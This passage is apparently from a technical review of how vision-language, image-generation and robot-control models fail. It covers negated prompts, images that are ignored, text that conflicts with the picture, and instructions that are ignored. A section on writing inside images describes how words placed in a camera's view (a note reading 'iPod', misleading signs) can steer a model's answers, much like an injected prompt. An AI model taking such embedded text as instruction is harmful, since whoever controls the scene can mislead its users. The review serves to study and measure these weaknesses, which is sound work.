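where $R^{+}$ is the score under the positive prompt and $R^{-}$ the score under the negated one. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8. If the tiger is equally clear in both pictures, the index is 0.

Three open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038 on about 152,000 pairs each. Two closed models scored higher on smaller sets, GPT-Image-1.5 at 0.093 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 0.090, but Midjourney v7, also closed, scored 0.027 on 228 pairs. The open models averaged 0.027 when Gautam and colleagues gave them the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, so easier prompts don't explain its higher score.

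A low index can have causes other than misread negation. A model that can't draw a tiger might score 0.2 with both prompts, which also gives an index of 0.

The scoring can also hide success. In an invented example, the three vision models give the positive picture 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60. The negated picture correctly has no tiger, but only the first model's score drops, to 0.05. The median then falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, so the index is just 0.10. Something like this seems to have happened in the study, because one of the three vision models accounted for most of the measured difference.

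Gautam and colleagues had people judge 600 pairs from two of the open models. People counted 6.2% of the pairs as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic scoring. But they still saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts, so the models did fail most of the time.

The models almost never drew something when the prompt forbade it but left it out when the prompt asked for it. The automatic scoring found five such cases in about 456,000, and people found three in 600. The automatic scoring makes these cases hard to find, because it counts one only if the requested thing is almost absent from the picture that should show it, which was true of only about 0.6% of pairs. Still, the human ratings support the conclusion that models usually leave the unwanted thing in rather than treating each prompt as its opposite.

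### Swapping the text encoder

Older versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, so improving how the encoder handles negation might improve the pictures. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on 229,000 image-text pairs whose captions mentioned absent objects, actions or attributes. They put the new encoder, NegationCLIP, into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the image network. On 107 negated prompts, the share of pictures that followed the prompt rose from 29.5% to 44.9%.

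Elfatairy and colleagues found almost no benefit when they used the same encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Accuracy on single negated statements rose from 44.1% to 44.3%. Overall accuracy, which also covers positive statements and prompts with up to four requirements, rose from 14.5% to 14.9%.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Park and colleagues' prompts included missing objects and actions, as in "a street with no lights", while NegT2IBench covers only attributes and relations. Park and colleagues also relied on mPLUG, an older vision-language model, to judge the pictures. When Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight such judges with human annotators, mPLUG agreed with the annotators least. Their own comparison of the two encoders is confounded, because they used a guidance weight of 9.0 with the original encoder and 7.5 with the new one.

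The image network probably limits how much a new encoder can help. It learned to generate images from the original encoder's embeddings, in which "red" and "not red" are very similar. Separating these embeddings helps only if the image network responds to the difference, and nobody had trained it to do so.

### Negated questions about a picture

Vision-language models handle negation better than CLIP but still make many mistakes. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, so negating it made the other answer correct. Across 20 models, accuracy was on average 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly,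 and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

A simple calculation shows how often the best model must have taken "not" into account. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the original questions and $r$ the share of questions in which the negation affects its answer. If the model otherwise answers as though "not" were missing, its accuracy on the negated questions is

$$ra+(1-r)(1-a)$$

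For Qwen2-VL-72B, this gives an $r$ of about 77%.

The formula also explains why larger models sometimes did worse. If a small model has an $r$ of 20% and answers 70% of the original questions correctly, it would get 38% of the negated questions right. A larger model with the same $r$ and 90% accuracy on the originals would get only 26%, because it more often gives the answer that was correct for the original question. Accuracy on the negated questions recovers once $r$ rises. Zhang and colleagues saw hints of this fall and recovery in some model families.

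Models may mishandle "not" partly because they rarely see it in training, since only 1.1% of LLaVA's training conversations contain the word. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the cause as unsettled and also mentions limited attention capacity in small language models. It cites a test in which LLaVA-1.5-7B agreed with false, negatively worded statements about images more than 40% of the time.

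Negation also causes trouble when vision-language models judge generated pictures, because their verdicts can depend on how the question is phrased. Elfatairy and colleagues asked such models about each negated requirement in two ways, for example "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" The two questions should always get opposite answers. The table shows how often they did, and how often each phrasing led to the same verdict as the human majority.

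| Judge | Right with positive question | Right with negated question | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 76.7% | 59.9% | 51.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4% | 59.7% | 40.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly gave the same answer with and without "not", so it often called the same bench both wooden and non-wooden, or neither. Larger Qwen3-VL models did better, but the larger InternVL3.5 model flipped its answer less often than the smaller one. These are all open models, and the strongest closed models of 2026 may be more consistent.

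### Retraining, steering and rewording

Fine-tuning on negated captions improves models that match images with text, but only part of the measured gain comes from the negation. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million captions that mentioned absent objects. In searches with negated captions, the right photograph then appeared in the top five results 57.8% of the time, up from 48.0%. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions for the same images raised the rate to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the negated captions.

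The effect on multiple-choice questions was clearer. Training on ordinary captions lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 34.7%, while training on negated captions raised it to 47.3%. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised it to 54.4%, but the score on negated searches then rose only to 51.9%.

A fine-tuned model can also learn a shortcut. CoN-CLIP, an earlier model trained to handle negation, scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, a test related to its training data. Park and colleagues note that captions with a negation are always wrong in CC-Neg, so a model can succeed by rejecting every sentence that contains "no" or "not". On a different negation test, CoN-CLIP scored 25.7%. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gave nearly the same embedding to all negated captions, whatever they were about. When Sammani and colleagues searched for "a kitchen with no fridge", the model returned pictures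 of a toilet.

*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) explains part of this problem by distinguishing false negations from true ones. For a photograph of a crane, "no crane" is false and should match badly, while "no truck" is true and should match well. CoN-CLIP was trained only on false negations and NegationCLIP only on true ones, and each did worse than plain CLIP on the kind it wasn't trained on. Xu trained a model on both kinds, and it improved on plain CLIP by up to 53% for false negations and up to 12.5% for true ones.

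**Steering** leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Sammani and colleagues took the direction $w$ that their classifier had found, scaled it to length 1, and shifted the text encoder's state $h$ towards it at every layer:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

With $\alpha=0.13$, the new state keeps 87% of the old one. On 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the share of top results that fitted the query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned reached 53.1%. This comparison used the largest of three vision-language models as the judge; with the two smaller ones, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher.

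Steering therefore worked about as well as fine-tuning on these queries, using only 4,000 captions and their negated versions instead of millions of examples. It may also cope better with unusual scenes, such as a giraffe indoors. It ranked a suitable picture first for eight of ten such queries, compared with six for plain CLIP and five for the fine-tuned model, but ten queries are too few to be sure.

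The shift uses the same direction for every query, so it can't by itself tell CLIP which object should be absent. CLIPGlasses, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not Just What's There*, tries to identify that object. It adds small trained modules to a frozen CLIP model and changes the matching score to

$$S=S_{\text{base}}-\lambda\,S_{\text{neg}}$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is CLIP's usual score, $S_{\text{neg}}$ measures how well the picture matches the negated thing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the query is "a building site with no crane" and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A site with a crane might have scores of 27 and 26, which give 14, while an empty site with scores of 24 and 18 gets 15 and now ranks first. (These values are invented.) The negative-prompt field in image tools works on a similar principle.

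CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on CC-Neg, slightly below CoN-CLIP. On the other test it scored 34.5%, which is still low but higher than CoN-CLIP's 25.7%, so CLIPGlasses transfers better.

**Rewording the request positively** needs no access to the model. The best evidence for it comes from the judges in the table, which checked the same pictures for the same requirements with both wordings. All five were 8 to 17 points more accurate with the positive question. To check that the bench is not wooden, software can ask whether it is wooden and then reverse the answer.

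For image generation, the evidence is less direct. The models in NegT2IBench produced a requested colour far more reliably than they avoided a forbidden one, so asking for a blue cup will probably work better than asking for a cup that isn't red. In the study by Gautam and colleagues, open models also responded more to opposites, such as "dirty" for "clean", than to "no" or "not". FLUX.2's index was 0.058 for opposites, 0.029 for prefixes, as in "unlit", and 0.027 for "no" or "not". However, the prompts differed between these three kinds of negation, and the vision models that scored the pictures may have recognised some concepts more easily than others.

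Some negations have no convenient positive form. "An empty street" can replace "a street with no people", but a building site with no cranes is harder to describe without mentioning cranes. The user can describe what should stand there instead, then check the image for cranes.

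## Does the model follow the instruction, the image or a habit from training?

Suppose someone uploads the photograph of the building site, asks what colour the crane is and gets the answer "yellow". The model may have taken the colour from the photograph, or it may have answered without using the photograph, since many construction cranes are yellow. To find out which, a tester has to change the photograph or the question and check whether the answer changes.

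### Taking the image away

The simplest test is to remove one input and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, the model wasn't using that input. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, applied this test to five early models that had learned to predict hidden words in captions and hidden objects in images. Removing the images made word predictions up to 25% worse, while removing the captions made object predictions only 1% to 10% worse. These models therefore relied on images to predict words far more than they relied on captions to predict objects.

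For a model that answers in text, the test compares $M(x,q)$, its answer to question $q$ about image $x$, with $M(\varnothing,q)$, its answer to the question alone. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that this gives only indirect evidence about the answer with the image. A model might use the image and still arrive at the answer it would have guessed without it.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images but never supplied the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions like those testers often add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.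 Someone whose image failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

Models also scored well on standard tests without the images. Across four models and six benchmarks, accuracy without images was on average 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep more than 60% of that score by guessing at random. The last column of this table shows GPT-5.1's results corrected for guessing, based on four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the two medical and biological tests.

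| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |

Even after this correction, about half of what GPT-5.1 achieved beyond guessing didn't require the images.

When images were missing, GPT-5.1 did worse if it was told so and asked for a best guess than if it was simply asked the question. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the guessing prompt in 23 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues conclude that asking models to guess, a common way to find questions that don't need an image, misses many of them. They suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image is there. A simpler possibility is that a model puts less effort into a question when told to guess.

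A model can do well on an image benchmark by using only patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the large vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The other models had not trained on that benchmark, so the result is better evidence about the test than about how those models answer.

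One remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the table's three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter probably keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so it may have replaced a score that was too high with one that is too low.

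*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains how training can produce a model that ignores images. When training with images begins, the language model can already predict answers well from words, so the image part has little error to learn from. If the answers can mostly be guessed from the questions, ignoring the image adds almost no error, and more data of the same kind won't fix the problem. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area.

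The paper also argues that a model without an image answers as if it had been shown the picture most likely to accompany the question. That picture contains something noteworthy, because that is usually why people ask about a picture. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported so many diseases.

### Replacing the object in question

Removing the whole image can't show whether a model used the relevant part of it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied this with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture contains a baseball glove. Without an image, all seven models scored close to chance, which doesn't contradict the results of Asadi and colleagues because POPE's short questions contain few clues to the answer. But deleting a random 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models and hardly changed it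 for two others.

Lan and colleagues then took pictures that did contain the object and altered them in three ways. They blacked out the object's own pixels, blacked out a whole box around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often models still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
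| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A "yes" can be reasonable when only the object's pixels are black, since its outline is still visible. The last column is stronger evidence, because the right answer there is "no". Some of those "yes" answers might be correct if the picture contained a second glove or the edit went wrong, but that is unlikely to account for half of them. The model probably infers the answer from the rest of the scene, as it might infer a glove from a baseball player on a field.

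Offering "unknown" as an answer made little difference for most models. Of the models Lan and colleagues tested, only InternVL3-8B ever chose it when there was no image, and it did so for 11% of questions. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B never chose it without an image, but did about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the image. They had apparently learned to decline to answer when an image was heavily degraded, but not when it was missing.

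### Familiar things with one detail changed

A picture of a five-legged dog conflicts with what a model has learned about dogs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on similarly altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, along with optical illusions and patterned grids. All five models answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones habit would suggest. On questions about animal legs, accuracy was 2.12%.

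The questions about optical illusions are yes-or-no, so guessing gives 50%. Without them, the average is even lower, at 11.4% across the other six kinds of picture. Some of the tasks were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used an easier test and newer models. Each of its 554 pairs of pictures shows a normal and an altered version of the same thing, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, while sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% and 49.5%.

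On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number, whereas poor counting alone should have spread the errors over several numbers. Accuracy on normal pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the largest version of Gemma 4. Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. For example, when an animal was missing a leg, they gave the usual number about two thirds of the time.

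**Do prompts to look carefully help?** Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures were altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." This raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, about a tenth of the accuracy gap between normal and altered pictures, and had little effect on normal pictures. The warning is therefore worth including, but it doesn't solve the problem. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models they tested it on.

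Vo and colleagues likewise found that telling models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped only slightly. Giving models examples of animals with extra legs didn't help, and some responded by questioning whether the examples were valid. Reasoning helped up to a point, but beyond that, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge pictures with code used its tools for only 30% of the questions.

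Changing the picture could help more than changing the prompt. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% in the study by Vo and colleagues. In CounterCount, blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as much as the warning did. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the habit seems to start when the model recognises the subject in the picture.

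The image encoder had often captured the change. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could count legs from the encoder's output with 95% accuracy. The language model evidently failed to use this information, which suggests that a better prompt could in principle help more than those tested so far.

### Text that contradicts the picture

A prompt can also include a document or description that disagrees with the image. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, had GPT-4o write false descriptions that would lead to a wrong answer, and put them in the prompt with the image and the question. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. These are some of their results on everyday photographs:

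| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with false text | Preference for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The last column covers questions for which the model gave one answer from the text alone and another from the image alone. It shows how many of the answers that matched one or the other matched the text. It leaves out answers that matched neither. The false text often led Qwen2-VL-7B to such answers, which is how the model could lose 35 points of accuracy with a fairly low preference for text.

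Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". Instructions changed it only slightly. In a separate comparison, Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was 16.8% with a prompt to focus on the text and 14.2% with a prompt to focus on the image.

Other studies found the opposite preference, for images over text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gave models mismatched images and captions and told them which one to report. Some models reported the caption when asked about the image, as Deng and colleagues would expect. Others, including LLaVA-OneVision, reported the image when asked about the caption. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training and also found that they often favoured images over text.

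Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They asked four open models questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers. They weakened the passage by replacing some of its words at random, and the image by blurring it. The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was clearer. On scanned documents, a slight blur moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's.

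The researchers describe the preference as a sum:

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log odds of the text's answer, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strength of the evidence from the text and the image, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives each source, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it receives either source. Evidence is positive if it favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the image's. The researchers measured the evidence by giving the model one source at a time.

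Suppose a passage says that the crane is red, but the photograph shows a yellow one. Let the weights be 0.6 for text and 1.0 for images, with no prior preference (these values are invented).

| Photograph | $e_T$ | $e_V$ | $s$ | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unclear | 4 | −2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Blurred | 4 | −1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Sharp | 4 | −4 | −1.6 | 17% |

In the first two rows, the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight, because the passage contains stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues think this explains much of the apparent blind faith in text.

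To test the formula, the researchers set its weights using cases in which at most one source was degraded, then used it to predict the model's preference when both were degraded. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. A simpler rule, in which the model follows only the source that makes it more confident, explained 45% to 61%. The models therefore seem to combine the sources instead of choosing between them.

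The formula may also help explain a result in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which the prompt stated a wrong number of objects. Models corrected the number less often as the true count grew. Larger groups are harder to count, so the image probably provided weaker evidence. Supplying a clearer photograph may therefore work better than adding "focus on the image" to the prompt.

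But the formula has no term for order. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* found that swapping the order of text and image could change which one a model followed. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) adds that when a test uses one fixed order, an effect of position can look like a preference for text. A tester should therefore try both orders.

### Writing inside the picture

A model can also respond to text that appears in an image. In 2021, researchers attached a handwritten note reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The note acted as an unintended prompt, because the user had asked the model to identify the object, not to read the note. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing this effect.

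*Dyslexify* (2025) attributes CLIP's vulnerability to writing in images to its training on captions. A caption often repeats words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign, so reading the words helps match the two. The same habit raises the score of "a photo of an iPod" for the labelled apple. *Dyslexify* reduces the effect without further training by switching off the parts of CLIP that respond most to writing.

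Newer models still have the problem. *Not What You Asked For* cites SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs containing misleading words, on which 99 models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to photographs of places and asked which country they showed. The text determined GPT-4o mini's answer 56.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 37.7% of the time. When asked directly whether the text fitted the scene, GPT-4o mini detected only 13.9% of the conflicts and Gemini 35.2%. Both are small, older models, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

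Text in an image can also strengthen a habit from training. When Vo and colleagues added a subject's name to the altered pictures, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, accuracy fell by another two to six points. Anyone who can place words in a camera's view can use this effect to mislead a model. Developers can't simply train models to ignore text in images, because users also want them to read signs and use numbered marks drawn on a picture.

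### Robots that repeat the usual task

Ignoring the prompt matters more when a model controls a robot's movements. Most of the evidence on vision-language-action models comes from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. A typical instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Many models succeed on more than 90% of the tasks, but they are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved only slightly.

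In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, one at a time. Moving the camera lowered success by about 62 points on average, while rewriting the instruction lowered it by 25.3, the second-smallest effect. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time with rewritten instructions, compared with 97.1% normally.

This could mean that the model understood the new wording, that it recognised a few keywords, or that it wasn't using the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely, because some rewrites had replaced the keywords with descriptions. Two further experiments pointed to the third explanation:

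1. **An empty instruction.** The researchers gave the model no text at all. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks of picking up an object, and clearly worse only on long tasks with several steps.
2. **A different target.** They kept the scene but asked for another object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task.

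The second experiment shows that the instruction isn't controlling the choice, because the robot went for the soup when the instruction named the tomato sauce. Success rates alone couldn't show this. A robot might succeed without an instruction because the scene offers only one obvious thing to do, and it might fail with a new target because it can't grasp that object. The models did need their cameras, since success dropped to nearly zero when every image was black.

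Fei and colleagues overstate their finding by calling the models in general "largely insensitive" to language. A 25-point loss is substantial, and the original OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8% with rewritten instructions. Their conclusion best fits the OpenVLA-OFT versions, which lost 14 to 22 points.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. A robot given the instruction "xxx" made almost the same movements as when it was told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot. These robots did not follow the instruction or the current image very closely. They seem to have recognised the general scene and repeated the movement that usually went with it.

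These are examples, not measured rates. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent about rewording, because its introduction describes severe sensitivity while its results appear to show stability. It is therefore better evidence about meaningless instructions than about paraphrases.

### Too few instructions for each scene

A robot model can learn to ignore language because its training data rarely require it. If every scene $I$ comes with only one instruction $\ell$, then a model that satisfies

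$$\pi(A\mid I,\ell)=\pi(A\mid I)$$

for its actions $A$ can fit the training data perfectly. The scene already identifies the task. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, cite a review of robot training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique.

Hou and Zhao gave robots several tasks in the same scene, with every object in the same place, so that only the instruction identified the task. If a scene has four possible tasks, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most a quarter of them. They tested π0.5, one of the strongest models on LIBERO, with 20 attempts per task.

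| Change to the instruction | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original tasks) | 40 | 93.8% |
| Different object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Different place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Different description of where the object is | 5 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action instead of moving an object | 3 | 31.7% |

Across all the new tasks, π0.5 succeeded 21.4% of the time. It sometimes picked up the right new object, but it never moved an object to a new destination in 260 attempts. So it used some words in the instruction more than others.

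The obvious remedy is to train on several instructions per scene. Hou and Zhao recorded demonstrations of some of the new tasks and trained π0.5 further, with these results:

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
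| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% doesn't show that the model learned to follow instructions, because with only one task it could succeed by replacing the old habit with a new one. In the other rows, the model had to distinguish between tasks, and the gains were much smaller or absent. Adding the original tasks to the five new ones made the result worse, probably because the original tasks again rewarded the model for relying on the scene.

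Hou and Zhao's experiments are too small to establish the fundamental difficulty they see for this kind of model. They trained one model on a single graphics card, using a method that needs little compute, and the 28% and 4% are 14 and 2 successes in 50 attempts each. Far more varied data might give a better result.

### How an ignored instruction can still cause failure

If a robot ignores its instruction, adding a few words should do no harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found that it can end nearly all success. They ran seven models through 93,800 attempts with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. One kind kept the original instruction and added one to three distracting clauses. Another deleted details, such as which of two bowls the robot should pick up. These are six models' success rates with changes of medium strength:

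| Model | No change | Reworded | Details deleted | Distracting clauses | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.5% | 61.0% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 64.0% | 52.5% | 1.5% | 59.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 70.5% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 62.0% | 42.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% | 44.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 51.0% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 37.5% |

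The first column isn't a good baseline for the others, so it is safer to compare the disturbances with each other. Even the mildest form of a disturbance nearly always lowered success by at least 20 percentage points, and often by more than 30. For example, very light JPEG compression lowered π0.5's success from 97.0% to 74.5%. Something about the disturbed runs other than the disturbance itself may have made them harder.

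On that comparison, deleting details affected OpenVLA-OFT hardly more than rewording did. It still succeeded 61% of the time under the strongest version, which removed 92% of such details. This agrees with *LIBERO-Plus*, where the same model could complete some tasks without any instruction. But a single distracting clause reduced its success rate to 0.5%.

Both results are possible because a model can disregard an instruction's meaning and still be affected by its words, which enter the network as tokens and change its internal state. Training on LIBERO only ensures that the robot moves correctly with a few dozen short instructions. Small edits to these may leave the internal state close to a familiar one, so the robot moves as usual. A long instruction with extra clauses may push the state far from any seen in training, where the robot's movements may not be sensible.

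The two models may instead have responded to the meaning of the added clause and gone after the wrong object. Or the software that passes instructions to each model could handle long text badly. Chen and colleagues list the format of the instruction, the model's attention and its training data as things to investigate, but don't determine which is responsible. Success rates alone can't settle this. Recordings of the arm's movements would show whether it headed for the object in the added clause or for no particular object.

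The column for deleted details also shows why low sensitivity to wording can be a failure. TBD-VLA fell from 65.0% with rewording to 40.0% with deleted details, while OpenVLA-OFT barely changed. A robot that depends on the instruction should sometimes pick up the wrong bowl when the instruction no longer specifies which one. TBD-VLA's larger drop therefore probably means it was using those details, even though a ranking by robustness would favour OpenVLA-OFT.

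A test of prompt sensitivity needs both changes that preserve the task and changes that alter it. With the two pictures on the desk, a tester could first ask the robot, in several wordings, to put the construction crane in the tray, then ask for the bird instead, leaving the pictures in the same places. A robot that always moves the construction crane would pass the first test in every wording and fail the second.
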